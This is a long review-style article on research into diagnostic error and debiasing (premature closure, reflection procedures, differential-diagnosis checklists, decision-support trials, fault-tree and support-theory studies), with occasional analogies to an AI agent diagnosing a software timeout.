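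The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long each student spent on each screen. Two judges scored every diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

| | No distractor | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Errors that matched the distractor | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
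| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |

Distractors in either position made the students significantly less accurate and more than doubled the number of errors that matched the distractor. Reading time fell significantly only when the distractor came first, by about 11% compared with cases without one. The students read the history faster and sped up even more on the physical examination, where the findings on the lawyer's liver and blood vessels would have pointed to cirrhosis. This faster reading fits premature closure better than a prolonged conflict between diagnoses.

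The experiment gives little reason to think that late distractors have no effect on reading speed, because the mean reading time with a late distractor lies exactly halfway between the other two means. A distractor at the end also leaves students almost nothing to skim, so their reading times would hardly change even if they settled just as firmly on the wrong diagnosis.

Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that shorter reading times don't prove premature closure. Students may have checked the later findings only for support for their first idea, which would be confirmation bias. The instructions may also have enlarged the effect by encouraging students to settle early. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and to bear in mind that "the first impression is often correct". The cases were written, and the participants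 were students whose accuracy was only 0.27 even without a distractor, so practicing physicians might react differently.

The team thinks misleading information gives physicians confidence in an early hypothesis, and that this confidence leads to premature closure. They therefore don't regard premature closure as a bias in itself. They add that physicians can resist premature closure if they know the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

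### Would a rational reader make the same mistake?

Norman's (2026) reply, *The stories the data can tell*, offers an explanation that involves no bias. The students did not know that the patient's history of cancer was a distractor, so they treated it as clinical information. A rational reader who applies Bayes' rule should also raise the probability of recurrent cancer after learning of that history.

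Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds between cirrhosis and recurrent cancer. The cancer history is four times as probable under recurrent cancer as under cirrhosis, while the examination and laboratory findings together are 20 times as probable under cirrhosis. Those findings alone give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of cirrhosis. Adding the cancer history lowers the odds to 5 to 1, so the reader is less sure but still favors cirrhosis, the correct diagnosis.

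Suppose a student doesn't know what the spider-shaped vessels mean and thinks the same findings are only twice as probable under cirrhosis. Without the cancer history, the student favors cirrhosis by 2 to 1. With it, the student favors recurrent cancer by 2 to 1 and gets the case wrong. Both readers updated correctly on what they knew, so the student's error came from knowing less. Norman's explanation therefore fits well with the view that missing knowledge makes people vulnerable to distractors.

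A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer wherever the cancer history appears, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Norman accepts that a Bayesian reader would show no difference between early and late distractors, and points out that the difference in this experiment was small. He is right about the students' diagnoses. Their accuracy was 0.11 with early distractors and 0.17 with late ones, which is not a significant difference, and they made errors that matched the distractor at nearly the same rate in both cases. These data alone don't refute the Bayesian explanation.

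An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with it. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues gave 72 residents (physicians in specialist training) in Rotterdam 12 cases with the same three arrangements. On the complex cases, the residents gave the correct diagnosis 43% of the time without a distractor, 36% with one at the end and 18% with one at the beginning. The difference between early and late distractors was highly significant, and late distractors had no significant effect on accuracy. Cases with early and late distractors contained the same information, so a reader who used all of it regardless of order should have done equally well on both.

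The residents may have been reasoning rationally in either of two ways. They may have treated a finding's position as information, since people who describe a case often begin with what matters most. Or they may have stopped gathering evidence once they felt sure enough. In the invented example, a reader who has seen only the cancer history already gives recurrent cancer a probability of 80%, and might reasonably stop there if they were in a hurry and a mistake would do little harm. Stopping there would be a poor decision in a hospital, where reading the rest takes seconds and a missed cirrhosis can be fatal. Norman's argument explains why distractors attract people, but it needs one of these additions to explain why early distractors mislead them more.

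Norman's wider complaint is that the same result can support premature closure, confirmation bias, a lack of knowledge or ordinary updating. He regards "premature closure" as a convenient label for the way someone reached a wrong diagnosis. But premature closure, unlike some of the other explanations, predicts that people will neglect evidence that arrives after they have formed a view. Reading time is only a rough measure of that neglect. A better test would put a decisive finding late in the case and check whether participants noticed it.

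### Knowing what separates similar diseases

If lack of knowledge makes physicians vulnerable to misleading cues, those who know more about the relevant diseases should resist them better. Mamede and colleagues tested this with 62 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged whether a suggested diagnosis was plausible in several cases, which made certain diseases easy to recall. Some saw hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and others saw a heart attack and a brain disorder. All then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled the diseases they had just seen but had different causes, so availability bias could lead them to repeat the earlier diagnosis.

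Afterward, the researchers tested what the residents knew about each disease. Findings appeared one at a time, and the residents had at most two seconds to decide from memory whether each was associated with the disease. The score that mattered was for discriminating features, the findings that help tell similar diseases apart.

The half with the higher scores averaged 0.35 wrongly repeated diagnoses across the four vulnerable cases, compared with 0.97 for the other half. On the four cases that did not resemble what they had just seen, the two groups made about the same number of these errors. The groups had a similar amount of experience. Both spent about 80 seconds on each vulnerable case, so extra deliberation does not explain the difference.

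Both groups took about four seconds longer on the vulnerable cases than on the others. Al Essa and colleagues observed the opposite in their students. The extra time suggests that the residents sensed a problem even when they could not solve it. The experiments differ in several ways. One used a recent similar case and the other a clue within the case itself, and the residents were told to be both accurate and fast but were not advised to trust first impressions. So a misleading cue does not always make people read less, and developers could not rely on an agent's short deliberation as a sign of a wrong diagnosis.

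The evidence that knowledge protects against error is limited because the researchers measured residents' knowledge and did not assign it. Residents who recognized more discriminating features may also have differed in other ways that protect against error. Errors in the less knowledgeable group rose from 0.61 to 0.97, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. A separate trial in Brazil, *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), supports a causal role because residents taught to tell similar diseases apart were more accurate a week later on cases vulnerable to bias.

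The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An early clue can suggest a wrong diagnosis and make the remaining evidence seem less important. The clinician's knowledge then determines whether a later finding is striking enough to reverse that. In the case of the infected leg, a rule requiring the team to list alternatives might have led them to include necrotizing fasciitis, but someone would still have had to recognize what the blisters meant.

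An agent diagnosing a timeout can have a similar problem. It may list its own edit, the server and the test as possible causes, but not know that an endless loop usually keeps the processor busy, while a test waiting for a reply leaves it mostly idle. It could then check the processor's load and still be unable to narrow down the cause.

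## Which interventions reduce diagnostic error in medicine?

Clinicians who reason badly might improve by learning to question a first impression, while those who lack knowledge need more specific help, such as a list of the illnesses that can cause a symptom. General advice about reasoning made little difference in most trials, and a structured review of the first diagnosis produced modest gains. Lists of possible diagnoses helped students a great deal when they included the correct one, but they have not clearly helped real patients.

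### Teaching clinicians to watch for bias

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes a clinician pause and carry out a particular check. One such rule is to look for a second injury after finding the first, which counters search satisficing, the tendency to stop searching once something has been found. In the first controlled test of such training with medical students, 145 learned forcing strategies during a four-week emergency medicine rotation and 46 did not. All of them then diagnosed cases on a computer.

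Two of the cases had a second diagnosis, which 54% of the trained students and 48% of the others found. That difference could easily be due to chance. In two other cases the correct diagnosis was uncommon, and 45% of each group identified it.

The last two cases had no second diagnosis and tested whether the training made students search too much. It did not, but 64% of trained students and 77% of untrained students reported a second diagnosis anyway. Many students were evidently willing to keep looking but had more trouble telling a real second problem from an imaginary one, and a rule to keep looking doesn't help with that. The untrained group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the training.

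O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a mnemonic short enough to memorize. The word reminds clinicians to slow down, and its letters stand for four questions: are they sure, what is lacking, could the opposite be true, and what is the worst case? Medical professionals and students solved ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Half of them, chosen at random, had to complete a SLOW checklist after every case.

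People who used the SLOW checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, and those without it solved 3.1. Both groups took about the same time, so the checklist may not have slowed its users down. In separate interviews, doctors who used SLOW while thinking aloud liked it and felt that it made them more accurate and thoughtful. Developers who ask users whether a reasoning tool helps could be misled by similar impressions.

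O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted about 168 participants, but roughly three quarters of the 300 people who started the trial either gave up or gave unusable answers. The trial therefore had less statistical power than planned, and its result is compatible with anything from about one fewer correct case to half a case more.

Studies of TWED, a Malaysian checklist, were more favorable. Its letters stand for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. The clinician asks which conditions could threaten the patient's life or limbs, what else could be wrong, whether there is enough evidence for or against the diagnosis, and whether surroundings or emotions, such as a chaotic ward or tiredness, are influencing the decision.

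In *Teaching metacognition in clinical decision-making using a novel mnemonic checklist* (2016), 21 final-year medical students taught the TWED checklist in a tutorial scored 18.50 marks on five cases. Another 19 students, whose tutorial covered reading electrocardiograms, scored 12.50. The difference is large, but the test favored the TWED group because it partly measured whether students followed the checklist. According to Thompson, Bujalka and colleagues (2023), in *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, the test assessed whether students could produce a second, more serious diagnosis, as well as choose investigations and treatments. Under the checklist's "threat" and "what else" items, students are prompted to look for such a diagnosis.

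Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, tried TWED again with 88 students and a different test. Each question added a finding to a case, and the students judged how it changed the usefulness of an action. For example, a student is considering an electrocardiogram for a man who has chest pain after a blow to the chest, then learns that the man's lower right chest is tender. The students earned marks for agreeing with a panel of ten emergency physicians.

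This time the two groups scored almost the same, with medians of 18.65 and 18.15 out of 30. The students with the checklist did better on the first five cases (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15), but not on the last five. Chew and colleagues think the checklist took time, so students had to abandon it to finish within the 30-minute limit. This is plausible, and some students said they had spent too long on the early cases and rushed the rest. But the early benefit is less convincing because the researchers appear to have compared the two halves only after the total scores showed no difference.

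### Second looks

A checklist takes time on every case, including the easy ones. Clinicians would save time if they could pick out their own doubtful diagnoses and revise only those. An experiment in Hamilton, Ontario, gave 47 residents the chance to do this. They diagnosed 16 written cases quickly, then went through them all again with an instruction to reconsider the evidence, in whatever way they chose, before confirming or changing each answer.

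They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322.

The residents had some idea of which of their diagnoses were wrong. The diagnoses they changed had an average score of 0.64, compared with 1.25 for those they kept, and the changes raised their average to 0.90. But they changed only 28 of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong. The researchers concluded that residents who lacked the knowledge to solve a case also lacked the knowledge to notice their mistake. Lack of effort may also have contributed, since the residents spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and only 17 the second.

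Making people generate alternative diagnoses does not necessarily reduce diagnostic error. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), students could name accurate alternatives but seldom switched to them, and they kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they did change it, they were as likely to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one as the reverse. Students who had to generate more alternatives were no better at correcting a wrong first diagnosis.

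An agent that lists three possible causes of a timeout could likewise go on to fix the one it suspected from the start. The list helps only if the agent compares the causes against the evidence.

### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection is a fixed procedure for making that comparison. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the steps:

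1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were true, but are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The Swiss patient with the infected leg can serve as an example, with a few invented details. Suppose that, besides the fever and blisters, the patient has pain far worse than the leg's appearance would suggest. The redness fades gradually into normal skin, the leg doesn't crackle when pressed, and the patient has been active and has not had surgery recently. The physician first diagnoses erysipelas.

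| Diagnosis | Findings for it | Findings against it | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erysipelas | Fever, redness, swelling | Blood-filled blisters, extreme pain | A raised edge where the redness stops |
| Blood clot in the leg | Redness, swelling, pain | Fever, blood-filled blisters | Recent surgery or a long time in bed |
| Necrotizing fasciitis | Fever, fast pulse, blood-filled blisters, extreme pain | None | Crackling from gas under the skin, though many patients never have it |

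The blisters count against both of the first two diagnoses, so a physician who has filled in only those rows has a reason to look for a third. This might help even a physician who did not first think of necrotizing fasciitis, provided they recognize the blisters as a warning sign.

The table leaves out how common each illness is and how dangerous it would be to miss. Erysipelas is much more common than necrotizing fasciitis, but a surgeon should examine this patient urgently even if the physician still thinks erysipelas is more likely.

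The effect of this kind of reflection depends on who does it. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. According to *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), a review of 15 years of research, the benefit depends on how difficult a problem is relative to the clinician's knowledge. Reflection helps little when a case is easy, because there is little to correct, or when the clinician knows too little to correct their mistakes. The mechanism is unclear, but the review's tentative explanation is that reflection helps clinicians recall and reorganize what they already know.

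### Does it matter which evidence people look for?

*Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether searching for contradictory findings is the part of reflection that helps, as the risk of confirmation bias might suggest. The participants were 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. They gave a quick diagnosis for each of eight difficult written cases, then saw the case again and gave a final diagnosis. Before the final diagnosis, the researchers asked one group for findings that supported the first diagnosis, another for findings against it and a third for both. A fourth group received no instructions about what to look for.

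| What physicians did on the second look | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Reread without instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Listed findings for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Listed findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Listed both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26. Physicians who searched for contradictory evidence did not improve more than those who searched for supporting evidence, and the differences among the groups were not significant. Each group had only about 40 physicians, so the study could have missed a small advantage for one kind of search.

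Every group had a second look, so the experiment cannot show that reflection was better than spending the same time on the first diagnosis. The physicians had also been told to make their first diagnosis as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, and some of the gain may have come from removing that pressure. No group had to analyze alternative diagnoses, which is a large part of the full procedure. Even after the second look, physicians got roughly three quarters of these cases wrong.

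### Do clinicians keep using the procedure?

A procedure that helps while a researcher gives instructions might still fail in ordinary work. Kuhn's team taught deliberate reflection to 28 general practice residents, who studied three worked examples and then recorded videos explaining the method to an imaginary colleague. Another 28 residents only diagnosed cases. One to three weeks later, both groups thought aloud while diagnosing four new cases, without any instruction to reflect. The residents who had learned the procedure used no more of its steps than the others did.

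The recorded explanations showed that the residents had learned the steps, but they may not have felt they needed them, or thinking aloud may have made both groups more analytical. Medical students may be more willing to change their habits. In a later experiment with 119 students, those who had learned deliberate reflection remembered more of the findings that supported the diagnosis they had not chosen. The researchers had made both diagnoses equally plausible in every case, so the results don't show whether the students became more accurate.

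This obstacle matters less for an agent because a scaffold can require the same steps after every failure, though the agent still has to carry them out well.

### How large are the gains?

Two reviews have pooled results from many experiments. Prakash and colleagues (2019) reviewed 44 studies published between 2000 and 2016 and estimated an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They found the studies of other methods too weak to pool. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, estimated an effect size of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29) for reasoning tools that clinicians could use at work.

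Effect sizes of this kind put different tests on a common scale:

effect size = (mean with the intervention − mean without it) / standard deviation

Staal and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for studies with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 means that the average person with the tool does better than about 58% of people without it. The figure is about 65% for an effect of 0.38, and would be 50% if the tool had no effect.

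The gain in correct diagnoses from a given effect size depends on how much physicians' accuracy varies. The confidence intervals in the *Think Twice* experiment imply a standard deviation of about 0.165. At that value, an effect size of 0.20 would add about 3 percentage points to accuracy, and 0.38 would add about 6. A gain of 3 points would leave most errors uncorrected, but it could still be worthwhile if the tool is cheap and many patients benefit. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important.

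The two estimates differ partly because Prakash and colleagues estimated the effect of guided reflection, whereas Staal and colleagues combined several kinds of tools and left out purely educational interventions. Staal and colleagues also removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool before the researchers measured its effect. This reduced I², the share of the variation among results that chance doesn't explain, from 70% to 38%. Training with a tool may therefore explain some of the larger effects in the literature.

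Timing may also have contributed to the gap, because Staal and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2021, five years later than Prakash and colleagues, and several trials published in between found no benefit. Chance may explain some of the gap too, because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. When Staal and colleagues compared subgroups of studies directly, they found no significant differences, so these figures don't establish that reflection is twice as effective as other tools.

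### Giving students the list

A differential diagnosis checklist supplies alternative diagnoses instead of asking clinicians to think of them. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a 30-second video of an actor and could then order any of 30 tests, from a pulse reading to a chest X-ray, before giving a diagnosis.

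Kämmer and colleagues asked a control group of students for only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group had the same task as the second, plus an alphabetical printed list of 17 causes of breathlessness. The list contained the correct diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and the researchers warned students that it might be missing. They made two versions of the list so that each patient's diagnosis was present for some students and missing for others.

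| | Control | Prompt to list alternatives | List with the correct diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Share of students' own lists with the correct diagnosis | n/a | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Diagnoses on students' own lists | n/a | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Tests ordered | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
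| Minutes per patient | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. Students who received it wrote down about four diagnoses, roughly as many as people in earlier studies considered without a prompt. In 31% of cases, they never listed the correct diagnosis. In at least another 16%, they listed it but chose something else, an error that a better list would not have addressed.

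Students given a list that included the correct diagnosis were about 23 percentage points more accurate than the control group, after adjustment for case difficulty. They included the correct diagnosis in their own lists more often and usually ranked it higher, though their lists were not longer. This supports the view that they knew enough to recognize the illness but had not recalled it.

Students whose list lacked the correct diagnosis were slightly less accurate than the control group, but the difference was well within the range of chance, so the experiment does not establish that an incomplete list reduces accuracy. These students were, however, about 10 points more confident than the control group after adjustment, without being more accurate. Having looked through 17 possibilities may have made them feel thorough. A long list of rejected causes could likewise give an agent, or the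 person who reads its report, the impression that no others exist.

None of the interventions changed how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were. This is weak evidence that longer lists have no effect on testing, because tests were free and students in every group ordered more than 20 of the 30, so they had little need to choose tests that would distinguish between diagnoses.

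The accuracy figures also give a rough estimate of how often a list must include the correct diagnosis to be useful. If it does so in a share q of cases, the expected accuracy is 0.75q + 0.43(1 − q), which exceeds the control group's 0.49 when q is above about 0.19, or roughly one case in five. This assumes that the missing diagnoses are no harder than the others, but in practice they are likely to be rarer illnesses, which students would find difficult with or without a list.

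### Real patients

Most of this evidence comes from students and written cases. Tung and Melchiorre's (2022) *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* reviewed 17 studies with 1,530 participants. More than half of the participants were medical students, and only 30 were attending physicians, who have finished their training. Eight studies reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and four measured something else. None tested decisions in a real clinic or followed participants for long.

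A written case is easier than a patient in some ways, because someone has already decided which findings to include and the researcher knows the answer. With a real patient, a clinician has to choose what to ask and examine, often while treating other patients, and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. But researchers often pick difficult cases in which a mistake is likely, which could exaggerate how much a tool would help with ordinary patients.

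A small trial in Iowa tested checklists with 14 physicians and 100 patients who came to an emergency department or a same-day clinic. After examining a patient, half of the physicians read aloud a list of, on average, 22 possible causes of the main symptom. This took 80 seconds on average, and the number of diagnoses they were considering rose from 4.3 to 6.5.

Physicians who used the checklist had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for those who worked as usual, but the trial was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Only one physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one after reading the checklist. That physician realized that medication, not kidney failure, had caused the swelling in a patient's legs, and the swelling went away when the patient stopped taking the drugs. No physician abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the checklist.

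*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, with 1,204 adults in four Swiss emergency departments. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Berlin experiment. The patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The departments alternated between periods of usual care and periods in which resident physicians used Isabel Pro, a program that suggests diagnoses to fit a patient's symptoms. The residents entered their findings after taking the history and examining the patient, and nurses reminded them to use the program.

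The researchers then checked whether each patient had a sign of a possible diagnostic problem within 14 days: death, unscheduled medical care, a changed diagnosis, or an unexpected transfer to intensive care soon after admission. In each group, 18% of patients had at least one.

This result is disappointing because the software had done well on test cases. A 2016 review had found that Isabel's suggestions included the correct diagnosis 89% of the time. If the figures from the Berlin students applied here, a list that good would raise accuracy from 0.49 to about 0.71.

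Several factors probably explain why nothing like this happened. The residents knew more than fourth-year students, so they probably needed less help recalling common illnesses. They also discussed every patient with a senior physician before the patient left the department, whether or not they used the software. A program also depends on the findings a physician enters, and a resident who overlooks a sign during the examination cannot enter it.

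The outcome was also a rough measure of diagnostic error. Specialists who reviewed a sample of records found a missed opportunity to diagnose in 54% of the patients with a warning sign. The rest may have returned to a doctor for other reasons. If the same percentage applied to the whole trial, missed opportunities would account for about 10 of the 18 percentage points. Software that prevented a fifth of them would lower the 18% by only 2 points, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop of 5. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely in these departments, but it can't rule out a small one.

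### When the suggestions are wrong

A language model can produce a differential diagnosis for any set of symptoms, so physicians no longer need a checklist written in advance. But the model's output may be false as well as incomplete. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested this risk in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

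The researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's advice but not the other's. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the 44 physicians consulted the model, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice.

The study compared good with bad advice, and no group worked alone, so some of the difference could have come from good advice raising scores, as the complete list did in Berlin. Either way, the physicians did not reliably filter out the errors. A scaffold that passes one model's list of causes to another model for a decision would carry a similar risk.

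### Practice with feedback

In recent research, the largest improvement came from repeated practice. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (Waechter, Kusnoor and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,066 students at five North American medical schools as they diagnosed up to 20 virtual patients during months of coursework. At each stage of a case, the students revised a list of up to five diagnoses and marked which findings made each one more or less likely. They had to order tests to see the results, and lost marks for ordering too many. Afterward, the software gave each student detailed feedback, and a teacher worked through the case with the class.

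The share of wrong diagnoses fell from 27% at the start to 9% after 20 cases. The average number of reasoning errors the software detected, such as anchoring, fell from 0.87 to 0.43 per case.

The study had no randomly chosen control group, so the students might have improved because they were studying medicine at the same time. But second-year students who were new to the program misdiagnosed about as many of their first cases as first-year students did, despite an extra year of medical school, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. By the end of the course, first-year students who had completed 20 cases did better than second-year students who had completed 10.

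The students may also have learned how the software awarded marks, and nobody tested whether they made fewer errors with real patients. The cases were typical examples of common diseases, and the students could work together and look things up. The program taught facts and reasoning together, so its results don't show which mattered more. The Brazilian trial, in which residents learned the features that separate similar diseases, has the same limitation.

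The scores suggest that the students needed to improve more at linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or weakened than at listing possible diagnoses. They began with 27% of the available marks for linking findings and 79% for listing diagnoses. By the end, these scores had risen to about 47% and 91%. The score for linking findings was also the stronger predictor of a correct diagnosis in the statistical model.

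## What happens outside medicine when people are made to consider alternatives?

The Berlin students whose checklist lacked the correct diagnosis became more confident without becoming more accurate. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a similar mistake when they asked college students why a car might fail to start. Some students received a diagram that omitted half of the main causes, and they allowed for only a small part of what was missing.

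### Causes missing from the list

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. The diagram was a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

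If people fully accounted for the missing branches, their estimate for "all other problems" would rise by the share those branches received on the full tree.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | If people had allowed fully for the gap | Part of the missing share they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.468 | 16% |
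| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 0.078 | 0.227 | 0.611 | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.441 | 41% |

People assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. In the first group of students, for instance, the battery's share rose from 0.26 to 0.43. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start.

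The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh, since they moved two and a half times as much of the missing share as students with the same pruned tree. The comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that knowledgeable people are less biased but still fail to adjust completely.

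Nobody compared these estimates with records of why cars fail to start, so the experiment shows that the list changed people's answers, but not that the answers from the full tree were right.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be reasonable if an expert drew the tree, but an agent would have little reason to place the same trust in a list it had just written itself.

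Suppose the list of possible causes for the timeout omits the slow server, which had a probability of 0.3. The probability of "something else" should then rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Someone with the students' habits would move only 16% of the missing 0.3 to "something else", raising it to about 0.15, and would probably not look for a fourth cause.

### How the division of a list changes its numbers

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general account of such effects. It proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A person judges how much support the evidence gives to a hypothesis H and to its alternative A, and the judged probability of H is its share of the total:

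judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for A)

Unpacking a hypothesis, or naming its parts, usually increases its support because it brings to mind possibilities that the broader description did not. "Death due to an accident" includes drowning and electrocution, but people tend to judge it less likely than a description that names them.

In the timeout example, suppose a person assigns a support of 5 to their own edit and 5 to "something other than the edit", so they judge the edit's probability to be 0.5. They then split the alternative into a slow server, a faulty test and anything else, and assign these 4, 2 and 2. The alternative now has a total support of 8, so the edit's probability falls to 5/13, or 0.38, although the person has no new evidence.

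This could help someone who is too sure of their first explanation. But splitting the favored explanation has the opposite effect. A list that contains "endless loop in the edit", "slow query in the edit" and "typing error in the edit" alongside a single entry for the server may make the edit look more probable than it is. The list should therefore describe the causes in similar detail. Making the numbers add up to 1 does not remove the problem, because the people who saw the fault trees had to make their estimates add up to 100 and still showed this effect.

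According to the theory, the probabilities people assign add up to 1 when there are only two options, while those they assign to several parts add up to more than the one they assign to the whole. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found two-option totals both above and below 1, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them.

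### Considering the opposite

A person can also question a belief without writing a list. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people judge new evidence about social issues and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

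Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, summarize findings that people were less inclined to dismiss evidence against their view when they imagined how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. They also report that people who saw conflicting evidence before searching looked less for evidence that supported their view.

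People told to be fair have to work out what fairness requires, and those who already feel fair have no reason to change anything. Considering the opposite gives them a specific question to ask. For example, someone who dismisses a study as badly designed can ask whether they would have objected to the same design if the results had favored their side.

An agent could similarly ask whether it would have reached the same conclusion if a test had gone the other way. Suppose it reruns a program after an edit, sees the program pass, and concludes that the edit was harmless. If it would have blamed a failure on a slow server, the rerun was a weak test, because the agent would have judged the edit harmless either way.

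The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In the *Think Twice* experiment, physicians gained no clear advantage from looking for findings against a first diagnosis.

### When a longer list makes people surer

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that trying to think of as many alternatives as possible can strengthen the original belief. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

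In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn the outcome and gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. The researchers told the others that one side had won, varying which side, and asked what chance they would have given that side beforehand. Those who were told only the outcome said 58%, and this increase is the usual hindsight bias.

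Two more groups first listed ways the losing side could have won. Students who had to list two said 54%, and the difference from the 58% given by students who listed none could easily be due to chance. Students who had to list ten produced almost nine on average, yet they said 68%, which means they thought the actual result was more predictable than the students who listed none did.

Sanna and colleagues think the students treated the difficulty of the task as evidence. Those asked for ten alternatives rated its difficulty 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for two, and they may have inferred that the war could not easily have ended differently. Another possibility is that the later entries on a long list are weak, which makes the whole list unconvincing.

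A follow-up study, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports the first explanation. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias unless people attributed the difficulty of listing so many to their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed. If weak entries were the whole problem, people's explanation for the difficulty should not have mattered.

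A language model can write a tenth cause about as easily as a second, so a scaffold that requires ten may not produce this effect in an agent. The later causes may still be filler, which the agent would waste time checking.

### Scoring evidence against each hypothesis

Intelligence agencies often have to choose between explanations on incomplete evidence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA.

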